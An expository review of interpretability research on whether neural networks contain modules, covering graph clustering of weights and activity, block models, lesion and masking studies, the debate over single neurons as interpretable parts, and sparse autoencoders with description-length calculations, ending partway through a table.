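A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, and each edge can have a strength. Filan and colleagues build a graph from a network's weights alone, without passing any data through the network. They make every unit a node and draw an edge between any two units in adjacent layers that are connected by a weight. The edge's strength is the weight's absolute value. In image networks, many units apply the same small grid of weights to different places in the image. There, each node stands for a whole set of such units, called a channel, and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute weights in the grid that links two channels.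 Table A lists these strengths, with A_ij as the strength of the edge between nodes i and j.

A graph of activity requires data. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, run a network on many images and record each unit's value before the ReLU. For each unit, they rank the images by this value. The strength of the edge between two units is the squared correlation between their rankings. Unlike the graph of weights, this graph can link units in the same layer or in distant layers.

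Both procedures discard signs, so a weight of −2 gives the same edge as a weight of 2, although one inhibits and the other excites. In the small circuit that Langdon and Engel fitted to colour and motion decisions, the cue worked by inhibiting the nodes for the irrelevant feature. A graph without signs would show only a strong link between the cue and the nodes it inhibits, which could put them in the same group.

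### Scoring a division

The standard score for a division of a graph into groups is modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/2m] δ(c_i, c_j).

The sum covers every pair of nodes. Here k_i is the total strength of node i's edges, m is the total strength of all edges in the graph, and c_i is the group that contains node i. The δ term is 1 if nodes i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term k_i k_j/2m is the expected strength between i and j if the edges were random but each node kept its total strength. Q is therefore the share of edge strength inside groups minus the share expected there by chance.

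Béna and Goodman's formula for their toy network is a special case. The network has two equal groups, and the share of edges inside them is 1/(1 + p). The share expected by chance is one half, so the difference is (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

A large graph has too many possible divisions to score them all. The Louvain algorithm, a popular shortcut, starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q most. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats until Q stops rising.

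Filan and colleagues use a different score, the normalised cut. For each group, they divide the total strength of the edges leaving it by the sum of k_i over its nodes, then add up the results. A lower score is better. With 12 groups, the score is 0 if no edges cross between groups and 12 if all of them do.

Spectral clustering is a way to find a division with a low normalised cut. It gives each node a position, with strongly connected nodes close together, and then groups nearby nodes. The positions come from the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where D has the totals k_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. For 12 groups, the algorithm takes the 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues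 and uses each node's 12 numbers as its coordinates. The researcher has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

### Charging for each group

A search for groups will usually find some, even in a graph that has none. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (Peixoto, 2017) demonstrates this with a random graph of 5,000 nodes with an average of three edges each, where every pair of nodes had the same chance of an edge. Reordering the nodes still makes clear blocks appear in the table of connections, and a different order produces different blocks that look just as convincing.

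Peixoto's remedy starts from a model of how the graph could have arisen. A stochastic block model assigns each node to a group and assumes that the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. A group can be densely connected inside, or it can consist of nodes that connect to the same other groups. The second kind suits layered networks, where units in the same layer usually have no direct connections to each other.

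More groups always allow a closer fit, so the model needs a charge for complexity. If b is the list of group memberships, the description length is

−log₂ P(b) − log₂ P(A|b).

This method again uses a two-part code, which *Urban Boundary Delineation from Commuting Data with Bayesian Stochastic Blockmodeling* (2024) describes as a message that first transmits the groups and then the network. The paper applies the method to maps of where people live and work.

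In Peixoto's scheme, the first part encodes the number of groups, then their sizes, then which units belong to each. For eight units in two groups of four, these take 3, 2.8 and 6.1 bits, about 12 in total. Describing all eight as one group takes only 3 bits.

An invented example shows how counting the bits needed to describe the groups sets the number of groups. Two layers each have eight units and 12 connections, whose strength and direction are ignored. In the first layer, the connections form two separate blocks of four units. In the second, they are scattered, with three inside each half of the layer and six between the halves. In the table, the bits for the groups record which group each unit belongs to and how many connections fall within and between groups. The remaining bits in each total record which units connect.

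| Number of groups | Bits for the groups | Total bits, separate blocks | Total bits, scattered connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| 8 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The shortest description of the first layer uses two groups, and the shortest description of the second uses one. The method determines these numbers itself. *Community detection in networks* (2016) calls having to choose the number of groups in advance the most important drawback of fitting block models without a penalty for extra groups. The simple version can miss small groups in a large graph. A nested version, which uses further block models to describe groups of groups, can detect much smaller ones.

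The description length here measures how well the groups compress the wiring. It contains no term for the network's activity or output, so a division can score well without helping to explain anything the network does.

### What early studies found in image networks

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) examined small image classifiers after pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. It compared each trained network with 320 copies made by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable (had a lower normalised cut) than all its copies. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their copies. The paper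 describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues then tested more networks. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, made fully connected networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

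They also tested whether doing separate jobs produces clusters. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen separately and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process each half by itself first. The results support the idea only weakly, because networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, as expected, but their normalised cut was no lower.

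Hod and colleagues tested the effect of removing clusters. They divided networks into 16 or 32 clusters, took the part of a cluster within one layer, and set all weights into and out of it to zero. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen units from that layer.

In VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, removing a cluster found from the weights reduced accuracy roughly 50% more on average than removing a random group of units. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group. Even there, unusually many individual clusters were very damaging to remove. Clustering can therefore find some important groups, but a typical cluster may matter less than a random group of units.

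A group can also be important without having a single function. To partially check whether clusters had one, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each whole cluster as strongly as possible. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters found from activity responded about twice as strongly to their best image as random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related things. But removing a cluster almost never hurt the classification of particular kinds of image more selectively than removing a random group did. They present the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

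### Starting from the job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that groups of units may be the wrong thing to look for. A unit can do little more than carry information for several calculations, while the weights perform them. The researchers therefore started with a task and searched for the weights it needs.

The method freezes a trained network's weights and gives each one an adjustable probability of being kept. A second round of training adjusts these probabilities so that the network does a chosen task well, with a penalty for keeping weights. This produces a mask that keeps some weights unchanged and deletes the rest. Inverting the mask provides a lesion test by deleting the weights the task needed and keeping the others.

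In one experiment, a network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The same weights could have done both additions, because the network received the pairs one at a time.

| Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, and the two copies show a double dissociation. A recurrent network separated its copies even more cleanly. A different network learned to add or multiply the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. It shared more weights between the operations in its first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on how similar the tasks are. Two well-separated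 modules may therefore have the same function, which is a problem for anyone who wants to assign one function to each module.

They also trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class of image left out, so that the masks deleted weights only that class needed. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply, while the other classes lost little. With the airplane weights deleted, the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues' clusters had shown almost no preference for particular classes in a network trained on the same photographs. The comparison is loose because the networks and tests differ, but it suggests that weights can be specialised for a class without forming a cluster of units.

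### Groups that exist before training

Tanner and colleagues provide the most direct lesion evidence for correlated groups. They trained a recurrent network to identify which of two noisy signals had the higher average. The Louvain algorithm divided the network's units into four groups by correlated activity, and two of the groups tracked the decision.

Tanner and colleagues then cut the connections from one group to the output. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero when the first signal was higher and was unaffected when the second was higher. Cutting the other group's connections instead reversed this pattern.

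The groups clearly influence the decision, but they may not perform separate functions. The activity of both followed the running difference between the two signals, with correlations of 0.78 and −0.86, so they seem to carry the same quantity with opposite signs. Two halves of a single comparison would produce the same double dissociation, because the network has only two possible answers. If a lesion removes support for one answer, the network will always give the other, and it will be right whenever that answer is correct.

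Tanner and colleagues also found correlated groups before training, when the weights were still random. Some units happen to receive similar weights from the inputs, so they become active together. For the input connections alone, weight similarity predicted the correlations almost perfectly (r = 0.99). In the trained network, the input connections created groups that carried the current value of each signal, and the recurrent connections transformed these into groups that carried the running difference.

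A correlated group can therefore form without having learned any function. Wiring is no more reliable a guide, since the worm's wired groups do not match its signalling groups.

### Skills and tasks in language models

Two recent studies of language models reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether human categories of thinking correspond to parts of the model. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. They treated whole weight matrices, such as those in an attention or MLP layer, as the parts of each model.

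To connect these tables to skills, Bhandari and colleagues first had ChatGPT 3.5 label up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills they require. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each table remained. A strong edge connects two tables that matter for the same skills.

The Louvain algorithm found groups of tables with distinct mixtures of skills. But when it grouped the skills by the tables they relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory, language or social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues also gave the models extra training on particular skills. Training only the tables linked to those skills changed the weights most, but it did not clearly improve accuracy more than training a random set of the same size did. Accuracy improved most when they trained all the tables.

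These results are evidence against a simple mapping from skills to large parts of the model. They are weaker evidence about smaller parts. Extra training is also an indirect test, because a model may learn a skill in a different place from where it already performs it.

Han and colleagues used much smaller parts in their study of 46 tasks. Besides the ablations, they measured how much the most influential MLP units overlap between tasks. They estimated a unit's influence by multiplying the answer's sensitivity to the unit's activation (the gradient) by the change in that activation between two versions of a problem. For example, a unit scores highly if its activation differs between "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table" and also affects the choice between "is" and "are".

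For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of units in both top sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on these overlaps. The groups largely matched the domains of language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, with an adjusted Rand score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

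The domains' units were mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language units also appeared in many early layers. This may explain much of the disagreement with Bhandari and colleagues, whose parts were too large to separate units within a layer. Bhandari and colleagues' questions also often required several skills at once, whereas the problems in each of Han and colleagues' pairs differed in one relevant detail.

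A domain in this study is still not a fixed block of units. An overlap of 12.9% between sets of equal size means that two tasks share a little under a quarter of their top units. Han and colleagues also grouped tasks, so their clustering does not define the boundary of each module.

The result does not seem to come just from shared vocabulary, such as words for people in social problems and words for objects in physical ones. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, represents such words but failed the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. The ablation results also do not seem to depend on the choice of replacement activations. Activations from a problem with a different answer could push the model towards that answer, but Han and colleagues got similar results when they used zeros or average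 activations instead.

The match with the human brain is less certain. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues assigned them to domains by the brain networks they probably engage. They also measured each unit's influence at the last position before the answer, so some of the overlap could come from units that prepare similar kinds of answer, such as numbers.

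### Modules as directions in activity

If a job can depend on directions instead of units, a search for groups of units may be too narrow. Saha and colleagues define three grades of modularity, each more permissive than the one before:

- **Unit-level modularity** means that different jobs use different units.
- **Orthogonal modularity** means that the jobs separate after a rotation of the activity space, which keeps all distances and angles the same.
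- **Linear modularity** means that they separate after a reversible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space within a set limit.

In each case, the transformed space has one block of coordinates for job A, one for job B and one for everything else. For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train the map so that a simple readout can produce the right answers for each job from that job's block. They then run the network, set one block to zero at every step, convert the activity back to the original units and measure accuracy on both jobs.

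The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if that difference is negative. For example, if the two ablations reduce accuracy by 40 and 30 percentage points on the jobs they target, and by 5 and 10 points on the other job, the score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

The networks had 256 units. The first two rows below add to the scores given earlier for two unrelated tasks. The third row is for a colour-or-motion task like the one Langdon and Engel used.

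| Jobs to separate | Type of unit | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Unrelated tasks | tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Colour and motion | tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the colour and motion networks, removing the 15-dimensional motion block reduced accuracy by about 39% on motion and by less than 4% on colour. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

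A flexible map might create a separation that isn't there, so Saha and colleagues tried to make the method produce false modules. On the colour and motion networks, learned maps scored 0.261 on average in this test, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also found little or no separation between tasks that should overlap. When one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added, the best score was 0.052 with softplus units and zero with tanh units.

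Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to image and language models. They trained maps to separate an image's content from its artistic style, then looked up each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block of coordinates. In the image model Swin-Base, the style block found 1.1 times as many style matches as the content block when the blocks consisted of units. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The content block found 1.02, 2.6 and 5.3 times as many content matches as the style block in the same three cases. Style separated poorly in ResNets, a widely used family of image networks.

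They found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models. But they didn't test whether removing blocks from the image or language models changed behaviour. These results show that the information can be separated, but the evidence that networks use such blocks as modules comes only from the small recurrent networks.

The method also lacks the main advantage of clustering, which is that researchers don't need to know the functions in advance. Saha and colleagues have to name two functions and supply examples that distinguish them before they can look for the blocks. It is not yet known whether the approach extends to more than two functions at once.

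## The view that single neurons are already the right parts

Saha and colleagues have to train a map before they can look for a module. That training may be unnecessary if the network's own units, usually called neurons, are already good parts to study. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most units in modern networks have jobs a person can understand. If so, researchers could use units much as they use cell types in a fly, and start experimenting on them at once instead of first learning a new set of directions.

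Activation functions give a mathematical reason to consider single units as candidate parts. Without one, a layer would only multiply and add, so a researcher could rotate its activity space and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the calculation, and no set of directions would be special. An activation function prevents this because it acts on each unit separately. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), this encourages networks to align meanings with units but does not force them to.

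### Why researchers stopped reading units

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the units and connections of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and saw how it built a car detector from units that detect wheels and windows. But one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no unit in the last layer was easy to interpret. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Other networks have polysemantic units too. In the image classifier ResNet50, one responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks.

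The leading explanation was superposition, which would make the mix of features in any one unit almost arbitrary, so a researcher could learn very little from it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes, including the sum-and-difference arrangement.

Single units looked even harder to interpret in language models. Anthropic (2023) scored the units of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year could explain only about 1.7% of units by its most generous measure. Most researchers moved on to learned features, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the need to go beyond single units as the consensus.

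Google DeepMind (2018) also cast doubt on whether easily interpreted units matter. Its researchers deleted units from trained networks and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important than the confusing ones.

### The cat and the car again

Cammarata now thinks that *Zoom In* misread its best examples. To find out what a unit detects, researchers often generate the image that most strongly excites it. According to a Chinese news report (高 [Gao], 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*), the old procedure left traces of whiskers and fur in these images because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team changed the procedure to match how real images activate the unit, and also looked for what inhibited it most. The cat and car unit turned out to detect V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame and the front of a car, and to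 be inhibited by round things.

In the other example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog units. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in dog units so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. As Gao explains, the supposed dog units detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. They feed separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

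For evidence that units in general are readable, beyond the two corrected examples, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had units for particular cars.

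*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier change of architecture, an activation function that raised the share of quickly interpretable units in language models from 35% to 60%. It may have done so by making other features harder to find, so a higher share of interpretable units is not enough to show that a network has no hidden mixtures.

Cammarata's team also tested the effect of scarce units by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and training the network from scratch. Each of the ten units took on a broader job. One covered curves and rings, which ten units for different angles had covered in the original network. If scarcity causes superposition, the units should have combined unrelated features instead. The result is good evidence that scarcity does not always produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about rare features, such as the many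 facts language models have to store that rarely come up. Rare features can share units with few errors, whereas curves are common in photographs.

For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model. He treats a unit's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He roughly estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts. For example, one unit responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one broad job or several.

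Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which the range of things a unit detects grows in small steps. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a researcher who sees only the finished unit could always invent one. The explanation is more convincing when the steps appear in order during training. Cammarata has watched units develop during training and says he found this pattern everywhere he looked, but counting how often it occurs in a random sample of units would give stronger evidence.

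### How a SwiGLU unit works

Cammarata counts the two signs separately because of the way units in most current language models work. An older kind of unit reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the output of a whole MLP layer as

y = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the input, kᵢ holds the weights with which unit i reads it, σ is the activation function and vᵢ is the direction that the unit writes. The layer adds y to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to.

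A SwiGLU unit reads two directions, a gate g and a second direction u, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If g · x is 4, the gate is open and SiLU gives about 3.9. The activation a is then about 7.9 when u · x is 2, and about −7.9 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about −0.14 when u · x is 2.

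The unit adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a direction that stays the same on every input. Only the amount and sign of what it adds can change. Positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions, so one unit can have two quite different functions.

### Strong activations and modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, including Cammarata, tested units in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers contain many small groups of units, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

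Tigges and colleagues set to zero the 92.2% of the active experts' units with the weakest activations. The model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Units had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile of their usual range or below the 3rd. A description that covers only these extremes can therefore capture most of what a unit contributes.

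For each occasion on which a unit was strongly active, they then traced which earlier units drove it and which later units used its output, a pattern they call a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, so each mode is a set of occasions on which the unit plays the same role. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the unit's subcircuits are similar in both. Most units had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal influence. Others had a few, such as a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

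A clustering method can produce tidy groups from almost anything, as one did from Peixoto's random graph, so Tigges and colleagues also use random directions in activity space as baselines. Each random direction mixes many units. If units were an arbitrary choice of axes, random directions should have modes as few and as coherent as those of units. A clear advantage for units would mean that the network itself makes them a better choice of axes.

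The next step was to describe units in words. Tigges and colleagues used agents for this, which are language models that can run experiments and revise their answers. Another model, given only the description, predicted whether the unit would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random. A description as vague as "American places" would separate texts about Colorado from most random text, but not from texts about Utah.

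In a more demanding test, simulation, the judge model predicted the unit's activation at each token in passages where it was strongly active, and these predictions replaced the real activations. They undid only 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the unit, even though units are easiest to describe when strongly active. In a third test, models used the descriptions to write texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests are a large improvement on what Yin and Cardona could do for fly neurons, where they could mostly check their descriptions only by comparing wording.

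Work outside Goodfire also supports using units as the parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP units are as sparse a set of parts as the features learned by sparse autoencoders. They traced circuits directly between units.

### What a unit adds to the output

A unit can seem to respond to unrelated things if researchers consider only the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each unit adds to the residual stream. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the unit adds "John" in both cases. An earlier automated description, based on when the unit activates,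 didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap read such outputs with the J-lens, which translates a direction in a middle layer into the words it represents. The method averages Jacobians over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each number in one part of the network changes each number in a later part.

Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because it counts occasions and his estimate counts poles. A unit could contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another without ever contributing both at once. Shone and Dunlap also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

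The result on facts gives less support to the view that each unit is a module. Researchers usually had to change many units to make the model get a fact wrong, and no single unit held the fact. Most of these units represented related concepts, so a researcher could still work out how the model recalled the fact.

Units are also useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose units by what activates them and what they add. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the units' output directions to the model changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

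### How few units are enough

The first detailed criticism concerned the claim that only a few units matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, which is active on every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active units, compared with the 7.8% they reported for the other experts. Ranking all the units together reduces the share to 12%.

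The critics then tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units; in the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more units that the number needed for each token still rose.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
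| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that single units are readable, but they mean that a complete account of one predicted token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of units. Arora and colleagues' circuits are meant to give a much shorter account by tracing only the units that matter for a particular answer.

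The router may also make units look more selective than they are. An expert's units receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and these are often similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. The critics have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

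Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. Researchers often want to understand a model because it might behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, so accurate predictions on ordinary text are not enough.

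Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greater, but not in MLP units, where she thinks it would cause too much interference. She also notes that a method for dividing weights into components found fewer active components than there are MLP units, whereas one might expect more if each unit performed several separate calculations. If she is right, units would be good parts for MLP layers, but how to describe the information that passes between those layers would remain an open question.

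Single units may be less suitable as parts in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that explanations based on units were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. This is consistent with Cammarata's view that better architectures made units more readable, but it means that researchers need to check each kind of network.

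### From readable units to modules

A readable unit may be too small to count as a functional module. The "John" unit has an identifiable output, but its effect depends on other units that respond to a Gospel or a piece of software. Studying it alone would not explain how the model answers either question. Tigges and colleagues claim only that units are meaningful pieces of computation.

A list of units is also long. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million MLP units. If each sign of each unit needs a 20-word description, the list has about 53 million words, or nearly two years of full-time reading. It would be much shorter than the model's 27 billion parameters, but it would leave out how the units combine, and a decomposition needs a rule for that. Cammarata proposes having agents run experiments at a scale that people can't. Agents could also make the list usable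 by searching it for the units relevant to a question, so nobody would need to read all of it.

Grouping units could shorten a description of the network. One way is to group units that detect similar things. In Cammarata's networks of different sizes, a single car unit in a small network corresponds to several in a large one, so "cars" could stand for the whole family. But recalling a fact takes units that do different things. A group of such units is closer to a functional module, and its boundary is harder to find.

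Researchers who choose units as their parts therefore still have to decide which units belong together. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) at first treated finding the boundaries between circuits as a detail to settle later, but came to see it as the main problem. Modes complicate the grouping further. The Colorado unit takes part in one subcircuit when the text is about the state and another when it is about tornadoes, so assigning each unit to only one group would sometimes misplace the Colorado unit.

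## The view that the parts are learned features and the circuits between them

Researchers can avoid the problem of grouping units like the Colorado one by using learned features as the parts instead. They train a second network to separate the original network's activity into features, then trace how the features affect one another. Cammarata thinks units don't need to be separated this way, but Shone and Dunlap, who also favour units, acknowledge that few current interpretability tools use them.

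The case for learned features starts from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. If a layer of 768 units stores 25,000 features, many combinations of features could produce the same activations, so the activations alone don't determine which features are present. But if only a few dozen features are active at once, most of those combinations are ruled out, and often only one fits well. A method that looks for sparse combinations could therefore separate features that no rotation of the layer's axes can. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes an ideal outcome in which readable features replace every component of the model.

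### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide layer of features. It converts a layer's activity x into a list f of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives a common form:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

W_E and b_E determine when each feature is active. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction, and together the columns form a dictionary of features. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a complexity penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations. Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of active features, but it changes in jumps, so training can't reduce it gradually.

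The loss uses sparsity as a proxy for whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers label the features afterwards, mainly by looking at the texts that activate them.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) adds a requirement called independent additivity. The explanation of several active features should be the sum of the explanations of each. If "French" and "recipe" are both active, a reader should be able to conclude that the text is a French recipe without learning a third fact about the pair. This is close to the requirement that researchers can study a functional module largely apart from the rest of the network.

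### The description length of a sparse code

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the autoencoder as a way to send a layer's activity to someone who already has the dictionary. The message lists the active features and their strengths. With D features in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, it takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The paper compares three codes for a layer of GPT-2 with 768 units. An autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The third code uses a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this code. The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the bits for the feature's strength by the bits that identify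 the feature instead of adding them. The autoencoder's code is shortest either way, but it has the advantage of being allowed some error, since it recovers only 93% of the variance.

The usual loss penalizes how active the features are but not how many the dictionary contains. Suppose one autoencoder has 16,384 features and another has 1,048,576, and both reconstruct the activity equally well. Identifying a feature takes 14 bits in the smaller dictionary and 20 in the larger one.

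| Features in the dictionary | Active features | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 32 × 14 = 448 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 × 20 = 400 |

The larger dictionary saves 48 bits per input, but it is 64 times the size. If each entry has 768 numbers of 8 bits, the extra entries take about 6.3 billion bits, and the savings make up for them only after about 132 million inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the bits needed to send the dictionary become negligible with enough data, because the sender transmits it only once. That argument holds for a computer, but a person would have 64 times as many features to read.

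Even the 48-bit saving depends on how the names are encoded. A list of names also records their order, which carries no information here. Without the order, the names take about 330 bits in the smaller dictionary and 339 in the larger one, so the smaller dictionary is slightly better until the strengths are included.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often contains narrower versions of the features in a smaller one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an autoencoder that learned dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Only some of these splits reveal a useful distinction.

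They use a small model to show why a sparsity penalty encourages splitting. Suppose 10% of texts are French and 10% are recipes. An autoencoder could learn these two features and activate both for a French recipe. It could also learn three features that are never active together, one each for French recipes, other French texts and other recipes. The reconstruction is the same, but a French recipe activates one feature instead of two, so the average number of active features falls.

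Description length doesn't always fall with it. If a feature is active on a share p of inputs, an ideal code needs an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits to record whether it is active. Summing this over the features gives the following totals.

| Texts that are French recipes | Active features, two / three learned | Bits, two / three learned |
|---|---|---|
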